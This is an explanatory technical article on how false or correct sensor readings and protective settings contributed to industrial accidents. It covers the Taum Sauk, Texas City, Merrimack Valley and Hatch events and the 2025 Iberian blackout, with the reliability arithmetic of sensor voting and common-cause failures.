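In 2004 AmerenUE lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane and replaced the level instruments. The new pressure sensors hung deep in the water inside plastic pipes. To avoid piercing the membrane, the installers attached these pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom, instead of bolting them to the wall. Currents from the pumps pushed the pipes sideways. Because the sensors' own cables ended at a fixed box on top of the wall, each bend in the pipes pulled the sensors upward and lowered the reading.

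Staff noticed the problem more than two months before the failure. On 27 September 2005 the controls showed a water level of 1,596 feet above sea level, but two employees saw water within four inches of the top of the wall. One of them removed a sensor that disagreed with the other two from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result. On 7 October staff saw that the pipes had moved, and the company lowered the level at which the last pump automatically stopped from 1,596 to 1,594 feet. This added margin, but the company left the pipes loose, so the error could keep growing. According to Water Power Magazine, the staff of Missouri's utility regulator later called the breach "entirely avoidable".

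Settlement had lowered parts of the wall, and its lowest point was at 1,597.0 feet. The original stop at 1,596 feet therefore left a one-foot margin for all errors combined. Hendron and colleagues found that the people who made key design decisions did not know the wall's lowest elevation to the nearest foot.

On the morning of 13 December, a pressure gauge in the power plant indicated a reservoir level 4.2 feet higher than the sensors did. The two had agreed closely the previous winter. During the next pumping run, the displayed level stayed flat for 12 minutes, although two pumps should have raised the water by about two feet in that time. The investigators' most likely explanation is that the sensors were rising as fast as the water.

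At 05:15 on 14 December, an operator stopped the last pump by hand at a reading of 1,593.7 feet, just before the automatic stop was due. By then, water had probably been running over the wall for several minutes. The operator and the automatic system relied on the same reading.

The plant had a backup, a pair of probes that signal when water touches them. Both worked in tests after the accident. But the upper probe was at about 1,597.7 feet, higher than 33 of the wall's panels, and the logic stopped the pumps only if both probes stayed wet for 60 seconds. Water could therefore pour over the low panels without triggering the backup. The upper probe's height helped cause the backup's failure to stop the pumps. An internal email from October suggests that staff thought they had chosen this height to keep ordinary waves from causing nuisance trips.

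The water tore a gap about 720 feet wide in the dam and emptied the reservoir in about 25 minutes. ENR's *Equipment Failure Possible Cause of Missouri Dam Breach* reports that the flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and injured his three children. The false reading does not fully explain the breach, because pumps had also overfilled a similar reservoir at Cabin Creek in Colorado and its dam survived. Hendron and colleagues count Taum Sauk's steep, easily eroded rockfill as a secondary cause.

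### Texas City

The most extreme error occurred at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, while workers were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet tall. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety Board, compares the level transmitter's readings with the liquid that was really in the tower:

| Time | Reading (share of range) | Level this implied | True level |
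|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It measured the buoyancy of a displacer, a solid body that hangs in the liquid:

upward force = liquid density × gravity × submerged volume

Once liquid covers the whole displacer, adding more does not increase the buoyant force. The force then depends on the liquid's density, which falls as the liquid heats up. This probably explains why the reading fell while the tower filled. BP's own investigation found that the transmitter was fully submerged shortly before the explosion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*.

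Technicians had also calibrated the transmitter for the wrong density, which CSB attributes to outdated data sheets. A correctly calibrated transmitter still could not have measured 158 feet with its displacer submerged, but its reading might have stayed at the top of its range, which would have been harder to trust. The falling value looked reasonable to the operator, who expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up.

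Other checks had failed too. Worn, misaligned parts had jammed a separate high-level switch. Technicians needed the sight glass, a window for seeing the liquid directly, to verify the transmitter's calibration, but it was too dirty to use. The day before the restart, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking critical alarms because there was not enough time.

Texas City is an awkward example of automatic action on a false reading, because the tower had no automatic shutdown for high level. The false reading stayed high, above both the 72% alarm and the 50% level that the startup procedure called for. The transmitter had reached 99% during the night, so even this faulty instrument could have triggered such a shutdown hours before the explosion. The first alarm sounded at 03:09, but the level had passed that alarm point 65 times during the previous 19 startups, because operators often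 kept the tower too full to avoid running it dry and damaging the furnace.

At 13:14 liquid spilled from the top of the tower into the overhead pipe, and three relief valves opened. Flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack, and the vapour ignited six minutes later. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

### Two overfilled fuel tanks

At the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, the level gauge on a tank stuck while the tank was filling. A stuck reading cannot rise to a higher threshold, so protection depended on a separate high-level device. That device was not working. According to the French Ministry of Ecology, maintenance workers who did not know how to operate it had accidentally deactivated it during a routine test.

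A French refinery overfilled a petrol tank on 18 January 2009 even though the tank's high-level alarm worked. Staff had known since 10 January that the tank's gauge was off by four metres, but nobody had corrected it. At 14:23, a mechanical contact on the tank's floating roof triggered the alarm, which was set for 14.6 metres, while the gauge showed 10.04 metres. Adding the known four metres would have brought the gauge reading to within about 60 centimetres of the alarm level.

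The procedure required staff to stop the pump when the alarm sounded, but they let it run for more than two hours. At 16:45 the control system reported a contradiction, because the tank was supposed to be filling but the gauge had stopped rising at 11.135 metres. This check used more than the gauge value alone, but it could detect the problem only once the reading had stopped moving. A technician sent to the tank found that petrol had already spilled. The damage and cleaning cost about €112,000.

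A surprising reading can be correct. A safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes a distillation column in which a temperature sensor read 121°C instead of the expected 102°C. Technicians assumed that the sensor had failed. Hours later an explosion killed 16 people. Investigators' simulations suggested that unstable nitrobenzene had built up at the bottom of the column, which would have raised the temperature, so the sensor was probably right. AIChE advises staff to treat an odd reading as correct until they have evidence against it.

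### Merrimack Valley

Every instrument involved in the 2018 Massachusetts gas accident was in working order. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), traces the accident to sensing lines that were still attached to an old pipe.

The local network delivered gas to homes at about 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi). Fourteen stations supplied the network from lines at about 75 psi. Each station had two regulators in series, a "worker" that controlled the pressure and a "monitor" that served as backup. A regulator is a purely mechanical controller with a setpoint. A sensing line carries the network's pressure back to it, and when that pressure falls, the regulator opens further to let in more gas.

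Columbia Gas was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. Both pipes had been supplying customers, and the sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station were attached to the iron one. Shortly before 16:00 on 13 September, a crew about half a mile away closed off the iron main, following a company work plan that did not mention the sensing lines. As pressure in the isolated pipe fell, the worker regulator opened further to restore it. The gas went into the plastic main instead, so the pressure at the sensing lines never recovered and the regulator continued until it was fully open. The monitor regulator also opened, because its separate sensing line was connected to the same abandoned pipe.

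Other sensors measured the rising pressure correctly. A control centre in Ohio received its first high-pressure alarm at 16:04, but its staff could monitor the network without being able to control it remotely. At about 16:30 a technician reached the station, heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off. At 17:19 another employee still measured 2.5 psi at a house, five times the normal pressure. The overpressure had led to fires and explosions that killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

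The station complied with federal rules, which required that no single incident, such as an explosion or a vehicle impact, be able to disable both regulators. The NTSB still judged the network's protection against overpressure inadequate. Low-pressure networks did not need a regulator at each house, so nothing limited the pressure between the main and the customers' appliances. The design also made a lost signal dangerous, because the regulators responded to a disconnected sensing line as they would to a real drop in pressure, by letting in more gas.

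Both the company and the industry had earlier warnings. In El Paso in 1977, workers isolated a section of main that contained the regulators' sensing lines, and high-pressure gas entered more than 750 customers' service lines. In 2015 Columbia's parent company, NiSource, warned in a notice that a broken or isolated sensing line would make a regulator open and could lead to a "catastrophic event". The notice required specialists to be consulted about digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, but the crew in 2018 was working more than 2,000 feet away.

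## Redundant sensors, voting and unnecessary shutdowns

The gas regulator station in Merrimack Valley had a backup regulator, but it failed along with the first because both sensing lines ran to the same pipe. Redundancy protects mainly against faults that affect one device at a time. Even against those faults, the value of a second or third sensor depends on the rule for combining the readings.

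Engineers write such a rule as "k out of n". In two-out-of-three voting, or 2oo3, the plant trips when at least two of its three sensors pass the threshold. The table shows how one faulty level sensor affects the fuel tank under four voting rules.

| Voting | Needed for a trip | One sensor stuck low | One sensor stuck high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | The only sensor | Missed demand | Spurious trip |
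| 1oo2 | Either sensor | Protection still works | Spurious trip |
| 2oo2 | Both sensors | Missed demand | Tank keeps running |
| 2oo3 | Any two sensors | Protection still works | Tank keeps running |

According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, if a trip needs k votes out of n, then k sensors stuck high cause a spurious trip, and n − k + 1 sensors stuck low cause a missed demand. Both numbers are two for 2oo3, the smallest group that tolerates one fault of either kind. With four sensors, the designer has to choose which kind of fault the group tolerates better. 2oo4 tolerates two sensors stuck low but only one stuck high, and 3oo4 does the reverse.

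Two-out-of-three voting gives the same result as comparing the middle reading with the threshold, so a single absurd value has no effect. Voting can also suppress noise. If each sensor on the tank had its own independent noise, the 2.7 false crossings a day at 4σ would fall to about one in ten years. But the noise came from turbulence in the fuel, and three sensors side by side would pick up much of the same noise.

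### The arithmetic of missed demands

The earlier formula for a single sensor's probability of failure on demand can be written as λτ/2, where λ is the hidden failure rate and τ is the time between tests. Suppose λ is one failure per million hours and technicians test the sensors once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then λτ is 0.00876 and the probability is about 0.0044, or one missed demand in 230.

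With 1oo2 voting, the protection fails only if both sensors have failed. At a time t after the last test, each sensor has failed with a probability of about λt, so the probability that both have failed is about (λt)². Averaged over the test interval τ, this is (λτ)²/3. Squaring the single-sensor average, λτ/2, gives (λτ)²/4, which is a quarter too low because both sensors' failure probabilities rise together during the interval.

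A 2oo3 group is disabled if any two of its sensors fail. There are three such pairs, so its probability of missing a demand is three times that of a 1oo2 group, or (λτ)². A 2oo2 group misses the demand if either sensor has failed, which doubles the single-sensor probability to λτ.

These approximations work when λτ is small. They also assume that technicians test all the sensors together and that the test finds every fault.

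### The arithmetic of spurious trips

Let s be the rate at which one sensor fails in a way that produces a false vote to trip. With one-out-of-two (1oo2) voting, either sensor can trip the plant alone, so the rate of spurious trips is 2s.

With 2oo3 voting, the first false vote occurs at a rate of 3s but does not cause a trip. A trip follows only if one of the other two sensors also gives a false vote before the first is repaired, which has a probability of about 2sr. Multiplying the two gives a false trip rate of about 6s²r. The same reasoning gives about 2s²r for 2oo2.

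The next table assumes that s is also one per million hours and that a repair takes 24 hours. All failures are independent.

| Voting | Failure on demand | Result | Spurious trip rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 0.0044 | s | one in 114 years |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 0.00003 | 2s | one in 57 years |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 0.0088 | 2s²r | one in 2.4 million years |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 0.00008 | 6s²r | one in 790,000 years |

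On these figures, 2oo3 misses about 1/57 as many demands as a single sensor and almost never trips without cause. Spurious trips would be more common in a real plant, because the calculation leaves out every cause that affects two sensors at once.

### Common-cause failures

The usual correction is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. This adds βλτ/2 to the probability of failure on demand and βs to the spurious trip rate, and slightly reduces the independent part. With β at 5%, the results for the same sensors are:

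| Voting | Failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0044 | one in 114 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.00024 | one in 59 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.0085 | one in 2,300 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.00029 | one in 2,300 years |

In a 2oo3 arrangement, common-cause failures contribute about 0.0002 to the probability of a missed demand, three quarters of the total, and account for nearly all the spurious trips. They almost eliminate the difference between 1oo2 and 2oo3 in missed demands, but 2oo3 still has about 39 times fewer spurious trips, which is a strong argument for the third sensor. Using that sensor in a 1oo3 arrangement instead would reduce the probability of a missed demand only from 0.00024, the figure for 1oo2, to 0.00022.

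One spurious trip in 2,300 years is the rate for a single group, and a large plant has many. With 100 such groups, it would have a spurious trip from sensor failure about once every 23 years. With 100 single sensors it would have nearly one a year, and with 100 pairs in 1oo2 nearly two.

β affects the 2oo3 calculation more than any other value, but the oil industry long had little data on it and relied mostly on figures from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. To get a better estimate, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested a β of 15% for process transmitters and 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 6% and 5% in the industry's 2013 handbook.

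At 15%, the 2oo3 group in the example has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0007, only about six times lower than that of a single sensor.

The new estimate is based on fairly little data. Hauge and colleagues found 112 dangerous hidden failures among 1,746 transmitters, and 32 of those failures involved common-cause events. That 29% share is about twice the β they recommend, but it probably overstates the risk to one voting group because it counts failures among similar devices that may not have been voting together. Results varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment. A plant with good maintenance might justify a lower figure, and the study includes checklists for estimating one.

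The model is also crude because it treats a shared cause as disabling every sensor, when it may disable only two out of three. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, the PDS method, which the Norwegian oil industry uses, doubles the common-cause term for spurious trips in a 2oo3 group. This would change the estimate from one trip in 2,300 years to one in about 1,100. Lundteigen and Rausand also warn against using the same β for missed demands and spurious trips, since a stuck actuator can prevent several valves from closing but can't make them close too early.

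Hauge and colleagues group the causes into design, environment, and operation and maintenance. For example, frost disabled all four level transmitters at Arkansas Nuclear One, and no voting rule could have recovered the true level from them. If one technician calibrates three sensors on the fuel tank for the wrong density, they will all give the same wrong level. A radar gauge would not share that error, because it measures the distance to the liquid's surface.

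Redundant controllers can also share a weakness. In August 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shut down Unit 3 by hand after it lost both pumps that circulate water through the reactor. Boyes and Weiss report in *Protecting Our Cyber Infrastructure* (2008) that excessive traffic on the plant's network had made the pumps' controllers stop responding. A water treatment controller on the same network also failed, even though it had two redundant processors. The plant's owner could not establish whether that failure had disabled the pumps' controllers or whether traffic from another source had disabled all the controllers.

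Problems with a shared component can affect two reactors. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) linked one deficiency to faulty capacitors in Unit 2 and a failed power supply in Unit 1. The power supply failure led to a reactor shutdown in November 2008.

Voting among sensors also doesn't prevent spurious trips caused by the logic or valves. The total spurious trip rate is the sum of the rates for sensors, logic and valves. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pressure protection system with four sensors in 2oo4 and two shutdown valves in series. Either valve can stop the flow, which is good for safety, but either can also close by mistake, however good the sensor voting is.

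### What to do with a sensor that has failed

Self-diagnosis reveals some failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Transmitters signal some of their own faults, and the logic can detect when one sensor disagrees with the others. A disagreement between two sensors reveals an error but not which sensor is wrong. With three, the logic can flag the one that differs, but this works only if the majority is right. At Taum Sauk, staff stopped using the sensor that disagreed with the other two, while the loose mounting kept distorting the readings. An attacker can also defeat the comparison by falsifying several sensors consistently.

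Engineers have to decide in advance how the logic treats a sensor with a known fault. If a 2oo3 group counts it as a vote to trip, one more vote is enough, and the two remaining sensors work as 1oo2. If the group ignores it but still requires two votes, they work as 2oo2. With the figures above, including the 5% common cause, until the sensor is repaired, ignoring it makes a missed demand about 35 times more likely than counting it as a trip vote, and a spurious trip about 39 times less likely.

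If a second sensor develops a known fault, the remaining one can't supply the two votes needed for a trip. Lundteigen and Rausand assume that the system then trips the plant automatically. They therefore count trips caused by dangerous faults that the diagnostics have found as spurious, along with trips caused by false votes.

A plant with a single sensor faces a starker choice between tripping on a revealed fault and ignoring it. For level transmitters, Ottermo and colleagues give rates of 4.2 safe failures and 6.3 dangerous ones per million hours, and self-checks reveal about 4.4 of the dangerous ones. If each safe failure causes a trip, a plant that also trips on every revealed fault has 8.6 trips per million hours, or one every 13 years per transmitter. Under the same assumption, a plant that ignores revealed faults has one every 27 years.

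Ignoring revealed sensor faults leaves the plant without protection until the repair is done, so the added risk depends on how long the repair takes. With a 24-hour repair, these faults add about 0.0001 to the probability of failure on demand, far less than the 0.008 from hidden failures. With a 30-day repair, they add 0.003. Ignoring a fault for a day is therefore easy to defend if an alarm alerts the operators and they can check the level another way. It is much harder to defend ignoring faults in a plant that leaves broken sensors in place for weeks.

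### When a shutdown does harm

All these choices depend on how bad a needless shutdown is. The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, counts spurious activation as a "safe" failure. OREDA, the oil companies' reliability project, counts it as critical because it stops production. A related standard for the process industries, IEC 61511, requires designers to estimate and consider the spurious trip rate, but gives no method for doing so.

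Besides lost production, Lundteigen and Rausand list other consequences of unnecessary shutdowns, including stress on equipment during shutdown and restart, a higher risk of accidents at restart, and a loss of confidence in the safety system. Some spurious actions are immediately dangerous. In one of their examples, a valve closes on the outlet of a separator, a vessel that splits the flow from an oil well into oil, gas and water. If the well keeps flowing, the vessel continues to fill.

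Sensor problems clustered around shutdown and restart in the French accident data, and the Texas City tower overfilled during a restart. *Cyber Security and Industrial Automation Systems*, a presentation by NRC specialist Shaw, describes shutting down most industrial plants as expensive "and even dangerous". He notes that most control systems have redundant parts and let staff repair failures while the plant runs.

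Designers can use the same arithmetic to judge when this danger should change the design. Suppose the tank has one real demand every ten years and, as before, 5% of sensor failures have a common cause. Replacing the single sensor with a 1oo2 pair then prevents about 0.0004 missed demands a year and adds about 0.008 spurious trips a year. The pair makes the tank less safe overall only if the expected harm from a spurious trip is more than about 5% of that from a missed demand. That is unlikely for a fuel tank, where the trip only closes an inlet valve. It is harder to rule out for a chemical reactor that can run away when it loses its feed or cooling.

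A trip can also set off further automatic actions. In 2005 operators shut down Hatch Unit 2 by hand because of a leaking condenser tube. The Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant's *Licensee Event Report* explains that the sudden drop in power collapsed steam bubbles in the reactor's water, which lowered the water level. This triggered another shutdown signal and closed a set of isolation valves. NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 13, 2025* (2025) describes a similar sequence after operators shut down a reactor by hand from 70% power, then stabilised it without complications. In both cases the sensors correctly measured a change in water level that the shutdown had caused.

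Some plants can avoid a full shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory examined selected reactor trips over five years and found that feedwater control was a cause of 27. Feedwater is the water pumped into the reactor or steam generators. The laboratory proposed redundant feedwater controls and a rapid but controlled reduction in power if the generator suddenly loses its load.

When a power plant trips, other plants have to replace its output at once, and the danger grows if many generators react to the same disturbance. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, cites security consultant Joe Weiss's estimate that replacing the output of even one reactor costs about $1 million a day.

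### The 2008 Hatch shutdown

That estimate appeared in an article about Hatch Unit 2, which shut down automatically from full power on 7 March 2008. An engineer had been testing a software change on a computer that collected water chemistry data. According to Boyes and Weiss, the engineer did not know that the software synchronised its values with a second computer, which ran the condensate demineralizers. These units purify water returning from the turbine to the reactor.

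The synchronised values were zeros, which the demineralizers' controller accepted as a valid instruction. It switched to manual mode with a flow demand of 0% and closed all seven outlet valves. Having seven valves protects the flow if one fails, but not if all seven receive the same wrong command. A 4-to-20-milliamp sensor signal makes it easier to tell a dead signal from a real reading of zero, because a dead signal is at 0 milliamps, outside the valid range.

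Krebs, writing in the Washington Post, reported that the safety systems had mistaken missing data for a drop in cooling water. This version makes Hatch a spurious trip, but it conflicts with the plant's own notice to the regulator, filed less than three hours after the shutdown. NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) reproduces that notice, which gives the water levels relative to the zero mark on the reactor's instruments:

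| Event | Water level |
|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | 3 inches above zero |
| Two emergency cooling systems start | 35 inches below |
| Lowest level reached | about 60 inches below |
| Top of the nuclear fuel | about 150 inches below |

The water level did fall, by more than five feet after the shutdown began, because the reactor had lost its feedwater. False data made an ordinary controller act wrongly, which created a real need for the safety system, and that system responded correctly. Better voting among the level sensors would have made no difference. In 1994, by contrast, a false low-water reading activated safety equipment at Unit 2 during a refuelling outage, according to Georgia Power's *False Low Reactor Water Level Signal Results in Automatic Actuation* (1994).

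The evidence for the software's role is weaker than the evidence for the falling water. In its notice, the plant said only that the cause was under investigation. The detailed account of the zeros and valves comes from a trade magazine. A spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, confirmed to Krebs that the update had caused a reset on the control system. Weiss co-wrote the magazine article and was a source for Krebs's article, so the two articles are not fully independent.

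The company said that the event never endangered the plant, and the lowest water level was about 90 inches above the fuel. But the flow in one of the two emergency cooling systems oscillated until operators took manual control. NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) includes a violation, dated the day of the shutdown, for water in that system's lubricating oil that had corroded its turbine controls. NRC did not connect the corrosion to the oscillation in the finding, and it rated the violation's safety significance as very low. Still, an avoidable shutdown had made the plant depend on equipment with a known maintenance problem.

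The reactor was offline for 48 hours. At Weiss's rate, replacement power for that period would cost about $2 million. The company's technicians already knew that computers on the business and control networks could exchange data in both directions, but they had not yet corrected the problem. After the shutdown, engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

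## When many devices disconnect at once

When Hatch Unit 2 shut down, other power plants made up for the lost output, but plants can do this only if they stay connected. All the generators on a grid run at nearly the same frequency, and neighbouring plants have similar voltages. Many of their protective devices also share a threshold, because manufacturers ship the same default or a rule requires it. If a disturbance pushes the voltage or frequency to that threshold, thousands of devices can trip within seconds, and each disconnection can make the deviation worse for the rest.

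Many devices can disconnect at once even when every sensor is correct. Voting among redundant sensors doesn't prevent this, because sensors that all correctly measure a high voltage will all vote to trip.

### How one trip causes the next

Suppose ten solar farms feed a grid with a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Each farm disconnects when the voltage reaches its threshold, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kV. A disturbance then pushes the voltage to 440 kV.

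| Thresholds | Farms that trip | Final voltage |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 440 kV | Ten | 450 kV |
| 440, 442, 444 and so on, up to 458 kV | One | 441 kV |

With staggered thresholds, the cascade stops because the first trip uses up only half of the next farm's 2 kV margin. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, express this as a ratio:

K = voltage rise at the next plant ÷ that plant's remaining margin

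A plant whose protection has no time delay trips when K reaches 1. If there is a delay, the rise must also last that long. The drawback of staggering is that the last farm in the example needs equipment that can withstand almost 458 kV.

When a generator that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the local voltage rises. Reactive power is the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies it raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

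Spain required its renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to output. At a power factor of 0.98, the relation is:

reactive power absorbed = 0.203 × power output

A group of plants producing 500 megawatts (MW) absorbs about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of reactive power. If the plants stop producing, they also stop absorbing reactive power, even when the voltage is already too high. Plants that control voltage directly would absorb more as the voltage rose.

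Power lines also affect the balance. A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power whenever it is energised and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current. Halving the current cuts consumption to a quarter, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

All these effects combined in the blackout that cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes the event as Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage and attributes it to several interacting factors.

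The voltage problem arose partly from the response to two oscillations in the grid's power and voltage between 12:03 and 12:22. Investigators traced one to power-electronic converters in southern Spain. In the other, large areas of the European grid swung against each other. Operators reduced exports to France and switched lines back on (11 of them, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026)). These measures damped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage because lines were carrying less power and more of them were connected.

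At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV and the oscillations had died down. The final collapse took less than 90 seconds:

| Time | Event | Voltage on the 400 kV grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small generators disconnect | Rising |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with a loss of 355 MW | 417.9 kV nearby |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW | 430 to 435 kV nearby |
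| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW | Above 435 kV in places |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Rising sharply in the south |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:24 | The links to Morocco and France disconnect | Collapse |

The three large losses add up to 2,010 MW. Investigators put the total at more than 2,500 MW by including about 525 MW from the minute before the Granada trip. Part of the 525 MW may have been a real increase in demand, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

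Each loss of generation also removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down. Albustami and Taha estimate that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption over 48 seconds. The Granada trip then removed 165 MVAr at once. The Badajoz plants disconnected 19 seconds later, and the next group followed within about a second.

### Correct readings and unsuitable settings

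At the moment of the Granada trip, the voltage on the 400 kV grid was within even the stricter 420 kV limit that Portugal uses. But the protective relay was on the other side of the transformer, on a local 220 kV network that collected power from several wind and solar plants.

A transformer can adjust the ratio between the voltages on its two sides by changing its tap, a connection point on one of its windings. The first tap change typically comes after a delay of 10 to 60 seconds, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation. During the incident, some grid voltages rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. If the grid side rises from 403 to 418 kV before the tap changes, a local network at 230 kV rises to almost 239 kV. EPRI considers such a rise the most likely explanation for the first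 trip, although many of the devices that tripped early left no high-resolution recordings.

If so, the relay measured a real overvoltage at its own location. Many of the other voltage readings were probably correct too, because the overvoltage was widespread. The problem was the settings and how the plants responded together. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the required limits, so they disconnected too early. Some also tripped without a delay to let a brief spike pass.

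The share of the lost output due to these settings is less certain. When the panel published its factual report in October 2025, it had not established why the Badajoz plants tripped or what caused most of the later trips. Companies in Spain had been slow to supply good data.

Even correct settings would have left little margin between permitted operation and permitted disconnection. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was zero or 5 kV. An upper limit of 420 kV for the grid would have left 15 or 20 kV.

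The parties disagree about who was mainly responsible. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that plants had disconnected incorrectly while grid voltage was within limits, and that conventional power stations had not absorbed the reactive power required of them. EPRI's review puts more weight on how the grid was run. Fewer large generators able to control voltage were online than on any other day recorded in 2025, and the grid had few other devices that could do so automatically. Both accounts come from interested parties, since Red Eléctrica ran the grid and the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review.

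The panel's findings support parts of both arguments. Spanish rules required conventional generators to meet their reactive power target at least 75% of the time, and several did not. But the rules did not specify how fast generators had to respond, and missing the target had no financial consequences.

Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could also have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and the cascade was too fast for them to reconnect it by hand.

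The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

### Why load shedding did not stop it

European grids use load shedding as an automatic last defence. When generation falls short of demand, the frequency drops, and relays disconnect groups of customers until supply and demand balance again. In both countries, these relays worked as designed after 12:33:19, but they responded to the falling frequency and could not correct the high voltage that was disconnecting the generators.

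Load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse. Disconnecting customers reduces the current on the lines, so the lines consume less reactive power and the voltage tends to rise. EPRI raises this possibility, but the panel concludes only that load shedding could not stop the collapse.

There had been a warning six days before the blackout, on the evening of 22 April, when the voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places. Protective devices disconnected some grid users, but the system did not collapse. EPRI found no comprehensive public report on that event. Three weeks after the blackout, an overvoltage separated North Macedonia's 400 kV grid from its 110 kV grid (ENTSO-E, *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025*, 2026).

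A better warning system would need the voltage at each relay, not just on the main grid. Albustami and Taha designed a method that calculates how an event would change those voltages and which plants would trip next. They tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relays' response time, and never labeled a plant safe that then tripped. It has not yet been shown to work in a control room, where operators often lack the relay settings and local voltages it needs. Without those data, the method reports that it cannot rule out a trip.

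### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

In Britain, a similar chain of disconnections lowered the grid's frequency until load shedding stopped the fall. The figures here come from the September 2019 technical report by National Grid ESO, which then operated the British grid.

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52, and relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. The fault caused a sudden shift in the voltage wave, like the phase jump that caused false readings in inverters during the Blue Cut fire. About 150 MW of small generators disconnected because their protection wrongly detected that their part of the network had become isolated. Generators have this protection because keeping an isolated section live can endanger repair workers.

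Almost simultaneously, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost 244 MW. The frequency then fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second, another common threshold for detecting isolation, and about 350 MW more of small generation tripped. The reading was again correct, but the rapid fall came from the loss of generation on the national grid, not from the small generators being isolated.

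Losses now totaled 1,481 MW, against reserves of about 1,000 MW. After a further loss at Little Barford, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers. That restored the balance, and the frequency returned to 50 Hz within about five minutes. The drop in frequency also stopped about 60 trains of one design, which shut down below 49 Hz. Many could not move again until a technician arrived.

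Britain has since changed the rules for small generators. They now disconnect when the grid frequency changes faster than 1 Hz per second for half a second, and they no longer use the phase-shift test.

EPRI describes a more severe case in Sri Lanka in February 2025. A prolonged fault on a local network lowered the voltage, and solar inverters across the country disconnected because their protection also treated the low voltage as a sign of isolation. The resulting blackout affected 22 million people.

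### Data centres in Virginia

Customers can also disconnect at the same time. On 10 July 2024, the grid in northern Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of demand. All of it was from data centres, and no utility equipment had disconnected them, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025.

A surge-protection device had failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnect a line when it has a fault, then automatically reconnect it to test whether the fault has gone. This line was set for three attempts from each end, which resulted in six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

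Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over the moment the voltage drops. Many of these backup supplies return to the grid once the voltage recovers. But some data centres count the disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

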